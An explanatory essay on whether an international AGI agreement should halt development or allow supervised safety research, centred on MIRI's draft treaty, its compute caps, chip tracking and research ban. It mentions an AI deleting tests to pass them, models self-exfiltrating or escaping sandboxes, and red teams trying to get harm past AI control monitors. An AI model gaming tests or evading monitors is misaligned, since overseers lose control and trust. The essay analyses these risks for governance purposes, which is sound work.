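# Should an international AGI agreement aim at delay or at safe research?

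## The choice between delay and safe research

An international AGI agreement would be a treaty, or something close to one, in which states restrain the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. No such agreement is in force at the end of 2026, though researchers have published several designs. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI that does nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people do. A single system could draft a lease, repair a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment. Superintelligence would be far better than the best humans in nearly every field, as chess programs already are at chess.

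These designs mostly respond to worries about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, an AI agent asked to get a program through its tests might delete the tests instead. A programmer can correct that small failure, but a superintelligent system with a similar fault might leave nobody able to correct it. Barnett and Scher (2025) call this outcome loss of control and consider it the default result of building superintelligence soon. Their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, also warns of misuse by terrorists, war between great powers and a lasting global tyranny. Many researchers rank these dangers differently or doubt them.

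States that took loss of control seriously would have to choose between delay and safe research. They could stop development for as long as it takes, possibly decades. Or they could continue research on advanced AI under secure, supervised conditions, in the hope of solving alignment sooner.

### Why one country cannot settle it

A superintelligence that escapes its developers' control will not stay in one country, and neither will a virus designed with an AI model's help. Every state therefore has a stake in what laboratories in other states do.

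Stopping alone is also a poor option. Barnett and Scher think a US-only halt would be unstable in the long run, because other countries would keep improving their systems until one built what the United States had declined to build. They do think a short halt could be useful if a country has a clear lead. It could stop first, use the time to negotiate, and show it was serious by giving up some of that lead. If the lead is small or gone, the United States and China would probably have to stop together.

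A government that suspects its rivals of cheating on an agreement has a reason to keep developing AGI. So does a government that trusts them, because it could overtake rivals that have stopped. An agreement therefore needs verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. Inspectors might visit a data centre, count the chips and compare the operator's logs with its declared work.

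Chips are the natural thing to count because advanced training takes many thousands of specialised ones, which are hard to hide in such numbers and are made by only a few companies. Many proposals therefore set limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at full capacity.

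Such a limit weakens over time, however, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If states set a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods halve the compute requirement each year, then after three years developers could build within the ceiling a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the states signed. The states could keep lowering the ceiling, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Barnett and Scher concede this, and add that countries may eventually make their own advanced chips, which would end the current concentration of supply.

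A long halt can also create an overhang, meaning unused chips or methods that would let capabilities jump if restrictions ended suddenly. If states banned large training runs for five years while the world's stock of chips doubled annually, developers would have 32 times as many chips when the ban ended as when it began. A long halt therefore has to limit chip production as well or lift its restrictions in steps, since otherwise ending it would be dangerous.

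### How capable AI is at the end of 2026

Present systems fall short of AGI, but their abilities are uneven, and in some kinds of work they have surpassed nearly all specialists. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, credits Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. On 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. AI is also speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express'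 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Human researchers still run the work there, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which has frustrated critics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Where success is harder to score, the systems do much worse. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

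### Four things an agreement could aim at

People who talk about "pausing AI" may have any of four aims in mind, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to the others.

A permanent ban would forbid building superintelligence, however good the science of alignment became. The Biological Weapons Convention is roughly similar, since it has no clause allowing states to resume making biological weapons once they have learned to handle them safely. Few serious proposals on AI include a permanent ban. Even Barnett and Scher, who would accept a stop lasting decades, describe it as a way to let a more mature field develop the technology cautiously later.

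Barnett and Scher favour a conditional ban, in which states stop the training of more capable general AI until stated conditions are met and a later decision lets it resume. The most important part is the resumption condition, meaning what someone must show, and to whom, before restrictions lift. Barnett and Scher's condition is "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, as thezvi relates in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Both conditions are vague because, as Barnett and Scher write, the field does not yet know all the technical problems it would have to solve. But impatient governments could declare a vague condition met too early, or cautious ones could refuse indefinitely to call it met, making the ban permanent without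 anybody having voted for that.

A pause of fixed length ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything in the meantime. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months, and many people still think of this version first. Rival governments can agree on whether the date has arrived, but developers can also prepare for it, which makes the overhang worse. Barnett and Scher do see a use for a short pause, of months to years, because it would allow time to build the inspections and institutions that a longer moratorium needs.

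The remaining aim is a controlled slowdown, in which supervised research continues and capabilities still rise, but only as fast as developers can show to be safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slowdown of this kind, urging developers to "pace the frontier". *AI #197*, by thezvi, summarises a second essay in which he renewed the call. A slowdown avoids a single day of release and keeps some of the benefits of AI coming. It is also harder for the parties to carry out than a halt, which requires inspectors to know whether anyone is training a forbidden model. In a slowdown, governments have to agree repeatedly on how much capability is safe, while companies and armies wait for a decision.

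The dispute is mostly over what researchers may do during a delay and what ends it, and rarely over whether the delay should be permanent. If alignment researchers need strong models to study, then a halt that forbids those models slows the research needed to end it, and is partly responsible for the decades its supporters expect it to last. But if building strong models for study is itself what creates the danger, then a research exception (a clause that permits, for safety purposes, work the agreement otherwise forbids) brings the danger back. Barnett and Scher mostly leave this question for later. They mention a single collaborative project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as one way development might continue after a halt, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their preferred course.

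### What "safe research" could mean

The least risky work is theory that needs no powerful model. A mathematician can try to prove under what conditions an artificial agent would let people switch it off, using only paper and an ordinary computer. Even a strict halt could allow this work. But nobody knows whether the proofs describe the systems that laboratories will eventually build, and with no such system to examine, a mistaken theory can go uncorrected for a long time. Theory also carries some risk, since a better understanding of how learning works may show somebody how to train models with less compute.

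Researchers can test their theories by experimenting on existing models. They can trace the computations inside a model, or deliberately train one to misbehave and see whether their methods catch it. Anthropic's test Siren, which thezvi's *AI #196* describes, places agents in 26 sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with various temptations, to learn whether they can or will try to get out. These experiments add little new danger, because the models already exist, but a method that catches today's models lying may fail on a model that is clever enough to recognise a test. The later states sign an agreement, the stronger the existing models will be, which gives researchers better material to study but leaves the world with more dangerous systems to look after.

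Because lessons from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones, there is a case for experimenting on stronger models under tight security. A treaty body, or a laboratory it licensed, would train a model above the general limit at a closed site, study it there and not release it. This would give researchers evidence about the kind of system they fear, but they would have to build such a system to get it, and design its containment by guessing at abilities nobody had yet measured. They would also have to convince outside governments that the site was not a weapons programme, which is much harder than convincing them that a data centre is switched off.

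Finally, AI systems could do the research themselves. Copies of one model can work in parallel around the clock, so this option could shorten a delay more than any other. But the same skills can be used to build stronger AI. If each generation helps to make the next one sooner, the result could be an intelligence explosion, which is very fast progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

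Nobody can say with much confidence how near that is. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up to the use of AI, but most of the reasoning behind the figure is secret. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised pilot that is more open to inspection. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and those using Anthropic's Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI to argue that, in practice, AI can handle only far shorter research tasks than the benchmarks suggest.

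For an agreement, which research tasks AI speeds up may matter more than how much it speeds up research overall. A script's running time is easy to measure, but deciding whether a system's goals are safe takes judgment, and is much closer to the test-design work at which METR's models failed. If AI speeds up the engineering of stronger models more than it speeds up alignment, then handing research over to AI systems will bring forward dangerous models by more than it brings forward the means of making them safe.

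### Secure against theft and against escape

Proposals for supervised research nearly always call for "secure" facilities. The word covers two jobs, and one is to stop people from taking the model out. A trained model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model. Barnett and Scher expect that AI companies on their present course will not be able to keep out a determined state's spies by the time they build advanced systems. A theft would give a government outside the agreement the same model that members had handled carefully, and the more groups hold such models, the harder it becomes to stop them all. Facilities also need to protect research methods, which may be short enough to write on a page or for a departing employee to remember.

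The other job is to stop the model from getting out by itself. It might copy its own weights to other computers, which researchers call self-exfiltration, or it might stay where it is and break into other systems over a network. This concern is no longer purely theoretical. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents that autonomous AI agents carried out in 2026.

Some measures, such as cutting a data centre off from the internet, protect against both theft of a model and harmful actions by the model itself. Vetting staff and guarding the doors, however, does not restrain a model that has permission to run programs on the facility's own machines. Supervisors also have to limit what such a model may do, watch what it does, and treat it as a possible hostile insider. Anthropic already plans to combine the two kinds of protection. Rodriguez reports that by the time AI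 lets the company make two years of progress in one, it intends to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. A halt would leave less to guard because it would forbid building the strongest models, but the models that laboratories already hold when it begins would still need both kinds of protection.

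## MIRI's draft agreement to halt development

In November 2025 four members of MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement with a commentary on each of its fifteen articles. Under the draft, states would stop training more capable general AI and stop most research that leads towards it, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing models. Two of the four, Aaron Scher and Peter Barnett, also wrote the research agenda that favoured a conditional ban, and the draft shows what such a ban might look like in law. The team presented it in 2026 at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

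The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the rules apply much earlier, to training runs, chips and research methods. Any development that breaks those rules counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. MIRI wants the halt in place before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion.

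### A coalition with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition open to every state and led by the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council that would act only by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. Its Director-General could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

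The vetoes make the agreement easier for both governments to accept, but they also weaken it. A member that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval takes consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of its own territory. China, for example, could do so even if American satellites had spotted an undeclared data centre in Sichuan. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both.

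### The training caps and the 16-chip limit

The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must first report the run and open their code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, since developers have released many of these publicly and nobody can take them back.

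The main cap is low by the standards of 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap low partly to allow a margin for better algorithms, and compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap warships they already had.

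Inspectors cannot enforce a training cap on chips they don't know about, so the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend.

Whether 16 is the right number depends on how much training such a cluster could do in secret. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in an 8-bit format, which stores numbers with low precision to save time. If the chips run at half their theoretical speed, 16 of them can perform about 16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by that speed gives the time the run would take.

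| Training compute (FLOP) | Significance | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring begin | 7.2 days |
| 10²³ | Cap on further training of older models | 72 days |
| 10²⁴ | Cap on new training | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Roughly the largest training runs of 2025 | 990 years |

Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴, which match the table except for rounding in the chip's speed. If the chips used the more precise 16-bit format, all of these times would double.

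MIRI concludes that a secret cluster could reach the monitoring threshold but that reaching the cap on new training would be impractical. It doesn't make the same comparison for further training of existing models, where the limit is less effective. Somebody could download a powerful open model and, in about ten weeks on an undeclared but legal cluster, give it as much further training as the agreement allows. Continuing past that limit would be illegal, but there would be no inspectors at the cluster to detect it.

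Other critics think the limit is too strict, because training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP have not caused a catastrophe and the draft forbids clusters that would need a thousand years to repeat one. MIRI says it chose the cluster limit to protect the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the real disagreement is over the cap. The thousand-year figure also assumes that methods do not improve. If negotiators wanted a secret cluster to need 50 years to match the largest runs of 2025, even after methods became ten times as efficient, they could allow about 32 chips on otherwise the same assumptions, only twice as many as the draft does.

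### Finding the chips and watching their use

Each member would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and register every chip. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. A university with 40 chips in a basement might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Members would update the register every 90 days, and a broken chip would stay on it until inspectors had certified its destruction.

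How easily intelligence services can find a data centre depends mostly on its size. Scher and colleagues think they can easily find one with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 H100s is therefore well below the size that outsiders can reliably detect. Domestic police and tax officials could do better with sales records and interviews, but only if their own government wanted them to succeed.

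Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each one from production to installation. The Council could also address part of the overhang problem by capping annual output, so that no country could stockpile chips and use them to race ahead after leaving the agreement.

In the declared facilities, inspectors would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would prevent large-scale training but still allow a model to run. Inspectors could also measure power use, or repeat a sample of the declared work to check the result. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

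This plan relies on an assumption by Scher and colleagues that, as of August 2025, merely running the existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption is now much weaker, because by the end of 2026 METR was attributing most of Anthropic's speed-up to its use of AI. If the halt began now, those models would still exist, and a government could use them to develop better training methods without training a new model. Inspectors would then have to know what the models were working on, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive.

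### The ban on research

Article VIII restricts research because better methods would let developers achieve more and more within the caps. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but see no way to avoid them here. They are especially concerned about sudden jumps, since gradual improvement would at least give some warning. Their example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate they cite, it cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress at once. An approach quite unlike today's might also need so little hardware that counting chips would no longer help.

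The article names four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways to spread training over many sites, or otherwise to train outside monitored facilities or evade the caps
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

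Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division within the technical body, with a representative from each member state, would decide what falls under these headings. It would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. The draft leaves almost all of this sorting to the division, which could also revise the categories as the field changed, subject to a veto by either founder. Members could not conduct, fund, publish or teach banned research. A professor who explained a banned training method in a lecture would break the rules, as would any laboratory that used it.

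Training runs above 10²² FLOP would also be limited to techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. Inspectors would read the code before a run began. If they found an unfamiliar method, they would stop the run and ask who had developed it, since it would suggest that somebody had been doing restricted research. With a whitelist, inspectors wouldn't have to recognise every dangerous idea, but harmless new ideas would have to wait for approval too.

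MIRI thinks tracking the researchers is feasible because there are few of them. It counted 2,708 contributors named in announcements and reports on six leading models, and estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps a few hundred of these are critical to the most advanced work. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with people in nearby fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do restricted work, track where they work now, and place auditors in some organisations. Members would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

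Researchers who lost their jobs would need other work. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful employment. AI research is harder to monitor than bomb-making because it doesn't require uranium or a conspicuous plant. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but concede that a few people working on an alternative approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

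### What safety researchers could still do

Article VIII doesn't exempt safety research as such, but allows it if it neither advances general capabilities nor makes the agreement harder to verify. Theory would mostly pass that test, and so would examining the inner workings of an existing model or testing how it behaves under pressure. Researchers could train small models freely, and larger ones up to the caps with approval. The technical body could also authorise exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for "safety evaluations" and other activities the Director-General considered safe. Under MIRI's plan, once the halt began, the world would put its efforts into alignment and the other problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence.

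The agreement could still obstruct some of the most useful experiments. A team that invented a training method to make models more honest could try it on a small model, but would have to get the method onto the whitelist before using more than 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s. If the method also made models better at following complicated instructions, as some alignment methods have done, the Research Controls division might class it as a capability advance and ban it. The technical body can also pause a monitored run that shows "worrisome" behaviour, which could stop a team from deliberately training a model to deceive in order to study deception. The Director-General could grant exceptions in both cases, but researchers would depend on that official's judgment and on two governments not vetoing the exception. This is one reason some critics expect the ban to slow alignment research.

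### A boundary that nobody has drawn yet

The most common complaint about Article VIII is that it does not really define what it bans. On an uncharitable reading, it creates a committee to decide what counts as research towards superintelligence and then forbids whatever the committee picks. The article's key terms are matters of degree. It is unclear how large an improvement must be to count as "significant", or when a drug discovery program that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code becomes general.

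The MIRI team largely accepts the criticism. When asked about the details, one member said they had no good answers yet and might spend a couple of months on the problem. The published draft describes its numerical thresholds as guesses, leaves many definitions to later annexes, and says its definition of AI may be broad enough to cover spellcheckers.

Scher and colleagues do have a precedent for leaving such decisions to officials. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it until the government releases it. For eight decades, officials have decided case by case what stays secret. However, American courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. The Supreme Court might have done so in 1979, when a magazine planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government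 dropped the case. Nuclear secrets also concern a fairly small set of facts that mostly originated inside government, whereas machine learning methods are public and taught in thousands of university courses.

Discretion would let the division respond quickly to an unexpected discovery, which a fixed list would not. But researchers could not know in advance whether their work would be restricted, and careful ones would avoid anything that might be, including safety work. If negotiators adopted the rest of the draft, most of the writing left to do would be in Article VIII.

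### States that stay outside

A state that refuses to join could take in researchers, undercut companies that obey the rules, or build superintelligence itself. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's reply to this objection relies mainly on the supply of chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the coalition included those countries and China, states outside it could hardly produce modern AI chips, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

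Members would have access to the coalition's computing centres, and poorer ones would get help with the costs of monitoring. States that stayed out would face restrictions on their AI services as well as their chips. The research ban would also apply to people abroad, so an engineer who moved to a non-member country to continue banned work would risk arrest on returning home.

If pressure failed, Article XII would permit "protective actions" against a project heading for superintelligence. These could begin with sanctions and go as far as sabotage by hacking or air strikes on data centres. A state that attacked would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat had gone. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its larger chip clusters,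 and accept that it remained a possible target.

Such threats might well deter a medium-sized country that imported all its chips. They would deter the two founders much less, since each could realistically be coerced only by the other, and both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention that each founder could hold a switch able to disable the other's chips, but they leave this out of the draft. The nuclear precedent isn't wholly reassuring either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues say that not even one superintelligence can be allowed, so a treaty with the same record would fail by their own standard.

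### A build-up in six stages

MIRI acknowledges that governments are not ready to sign the full agreement, and sketches a way to reach it gradually. It presents this path as one possibility and does not recommend it.

The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. In the second stage, they would set up secure lines between officials and warn each other before major training runs. The third stage would include trials of the inspection methods and negotiations on binding limits. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. The fifth would be the long halt, during which the world would work on the problems of alignment, misuse and the concentration of power. In the sixth, states would build superintelligence using what they had learned.

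The early stages require little of either side, and a government that abandoned the plan halfway would still have better communications with its rival. But moving gradually conflicts with MIRI's argument against waiting, which is that chips spread, algorithms improve and secret facilities become more likely each year. Every year spent on the first three stages therefore makes the fourth harder to enforce. The draft allows the limits to change but contains no schedule, so a slow build-up could end with governments signing an agreement whose limits were already out of date.

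### Why prepare for decades, and what would end the halt

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that it would be unwise to trust a rushed solution when a mistake could be final. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Leaders can end a decades-long agreement early, but if they plan for only five years, they may find that they need longer and have no way to continue. They add that governments would want years in any case to deal with unemployment and misuse of AI, and to prevent a few people from gaining control of everyone else.

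They also doubt that AI systems could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research. Early AGIs may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the systems or find a way to get honest work out of untrusted ones, and the authors think neither is likely. They argue this only briefly and refer to longer debates elsewhere, although the point matters a great deal to their conclusion.

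MIRI suggests four conditions for lifting the restrictions. The alignment field would need a years-long record of solving the problems it set itself, and experts would need to agree that its methods work on superintelligence. States would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the balance of power.

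These conditions appear in the explanation of the agreement but not in its articles, which state only that it lasts indefinitely. Changing the agreement requires consensus on the Council, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt on its own, whatever its reasons. A review conference would meet every three years, but it could not lift the halt.

### Other proposals for lifting a ban

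The best-known condition comes from an October 2025 statement that tens of thousands of people signed. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scher and colleagues cite the statement in the conference version of their paper and present their agreement as a way to implement such a prohibition.

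The statement requires the public's agreement, whereas under the draft two governments could lift the halt against the wishes of most people on earth. The draft's scientific requirement is stricter, because a consensus could rest on a persuasive theory alone, while the draft also requires years of results. The statement doesn't say who would judge whether a consensus existed. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a British peer, repeated both of the statement's conditions in February 2026 when he called for Britain to lead an international pause, but his *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* doesn't say who would judge this either.

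Unlike MIRI's draft, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would let developers keep training above a compute threshold as long as auditors were satisfied with their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The difference between the two agreements matters most when experts cannot agree whether a system is dangerous. Work would probably continue under the conditional treaty, while the halt would stay in force under MIRI's draft. The conditional treaty would therefore hold back less useful work if the fears proved exaggerated. But the institutes would have to recognise danger in time, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can do reliably.

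Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, gives no condition for ending a ban. In June 2026, he argued in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that AI companies do not understand the systems they build and that research on controlling AI is falling far behind its growing abilities. He also argued that even if one brilliant scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. That is a good reason to have international rules even after alignment is solved, but it doesn't settle whether a ban should last once everyone has the solution and inspectors can check that they use it.

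By September Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for "pacing" AI development, and Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, replied that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else, without a global regulator, while other AI development continues for defence and competitiveness. His proposal would restrict industry much less than MIRI's draft, which would stop most advanced training, but it is also much vaguer about where the ban begins. Neither of Miotti's articles proposes a threshold that would show when a company had gone too far, so a company could train a better general model every six months and say each time that it was building something short of superintelligence.

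His campaign has had some success in Britain. On 8 September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

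Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, and that a ban could deprive people of tools against pandemics and climate change. The same system that could design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine. MIRI's draft partly answers this objection by explicitly permitting AI research for drug discovery. But that exemption would not allow anyone to build a stronger general model, even if general models turned out to be the best at designing vaccines.

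## The argument for making safe research the goal

Many people who want an agreement to promote safety research share MIRI's fear of superintelligence but disagree with MIRI about how to use the time an agreement would provide. In the online discussion of MIRI's draft, one critic who favours a controlled slowdown agreed with much of it but objected that it blurs the difference between needing a halt of decades and possibly needing one. The critic accepts only that such a halt might be needed. If researchers could solve alignment in ten years with good models and plenty of computing power, an agreement that denied them those resources would waste time the world might not have.

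The argument, as the critic made it there and in a later discussion, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. International agreements tend to break down, so a halt may end before researchers have finished.
2. Calendar time is only one of the things safety research needs.
3. Researchers also need capable AI models, computing power, money and talented colleagues.
4. They can study some models stronger than today's at low risk.
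5. An agreement should therefore speed up that research for as long as it lasts.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal for a slowdown with open research, rests on a similar view. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to happen "over the course of many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of in a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion holds only if faster research adds less danger than it avoids.

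### How long would a halt last?

The critic says a slowdown is preferable mainly because of the risk of breakdown, and mentions several war games in which this kind of agreement often fell apart. War games can reveal ways for an agreement to fail, but they can't show how often real governments would let it fail, because the organisers choose the rules and the players have nothing at stake.

A halt could break down in several ways, according to a comment on Raemon's *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff*, an essay that leans towards a halt. An election or a death could bring in a leader who opposes the agreement. Power could shift between countries. States could get better at hiding data centres, or developers could find more efficient methods through small experiments that are hard to ban. The commenter fears that the world would then rush through the remaining stages of development and face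 about as much danger as if it had never stopped, especially if the halt had also held back safety research.

Another commenter there suspects that leaders have a private motive to cheat, because most of them are over 50 and will probably die of natural causes unless advanced AI transforms medicine soon. Some might quietly accept a 20% chance of catastrophe in return for a much longer life. Others replied that most people would be horrified by even a 5% chance of destroying the world, and that many who hear about radical life extension dismiss it as science fiction.

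Nearly all of these problems threaten a slowdown as well. A new president could abandon either kind of agreement, and a government willing to hide a data centre from inspectors would do so under both. Raemon points out that both plans begin with the same enormous political task of gathering the world's AI chips where rival governments can monitor them. After that, a halt is simpler, because officials running a slowdown would have to keep distinguishing safe training runs from slightly less safe ones while companies lobbied them for favours.

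Advocates of a slowdown answer that countries would have more reason to stay in one than in a full shutdown. Plan A presents a shutdown sympathetically but argues that it would be unstable and hard to sell, according to the blogger Zvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. It proposes to keep AI moving forward and share the proceeds. A government whose economy was growing quickly under the agreement would lose something by leaving, but it would also have much better AI to race with than it would after a shutdown.

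Nobody has tried either kind of agreement for AI, so any estimate of how long one would last is a guess. The risk that an agreement will collapse is a good reason to hurry, but it favours a slowdown over a halt only if the slowdown would last about as long as the halt.

### What researchers need besides time

The critic asked MIRI to compare the value of an extra year of research with and without smart AIs to experiment on. Researchers studying deception can learn more from a model that deceives skilfully than from one that does so clumsily. A strong model can also write the code for an experiment, run hundreds of variations and look for mistakes in the analysis.

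Making superintelligence safe may take far more work than people can do alone. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith writes that the work could be vast and difficult, and that humans are slow and scarce compared with AI systems. Carlsmith therefore wants AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. With such AI, the world could do everything human researchers would have done, but much faster.

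How much extra researchers would speed up alignment depends on whether the work can be divided among them. *A note about differential technological development* gives a toy example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of those, 900 can be done in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI were 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal even if doing so got all the parallel work finished, because the 25-year pieces would have only 24 years.

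Some research has to be done in sequence. A theorist might spend six years on a definition of safe behaviour, discover that it is wrong, and only then be able to start on the right one. AI systems that think faster than people might shorten those six years. But they would have to be good at noticing when a whole approach is mistaken, and that ability is much harder to test than the ability to fix a program.

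A defender of the halt gave a more practical reply in late 2025, predicting that researchers would benefit a great deal from the models of the following one to three years simply by learning to use them better. The first of those models now exist, so a halt that began today would leave researchers with capable assistants and years to build tools around them. The case for stronger models depends on what they would add to that, and it weakens as the available models improve.

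Raemon thinks that when a competitor is about to release its next model, economic pressure badly biases people's judgment of whether their methods are good enough. A halt would remove that pressure, but so could a slowdown if a trusted third party, rather than the developer, decided when the next training run could begin.

### Can researchers study stronger models safely?

The critic's proposal relies on AI control, which means setting up safeguards so that a model can't do serious harm even if it tries. For example, researchers might let a model edit their code but have a weaker, trusted model check every change and require a person's approval for any that look suspicious. In a control evaluation, a team plays the part of a hostile model and tries to get something harmful past these safeguards. If the team keeps failing, researchers have some reason to go on working with the real model.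 The critic would do alignment research on the most capable models that pass such tests. The critic thinks people could plausibly control moderately superhuman AI in some fields, but is not confident of it. If control failed, the fallback would be to stop and look for ways to increase human intelligence.

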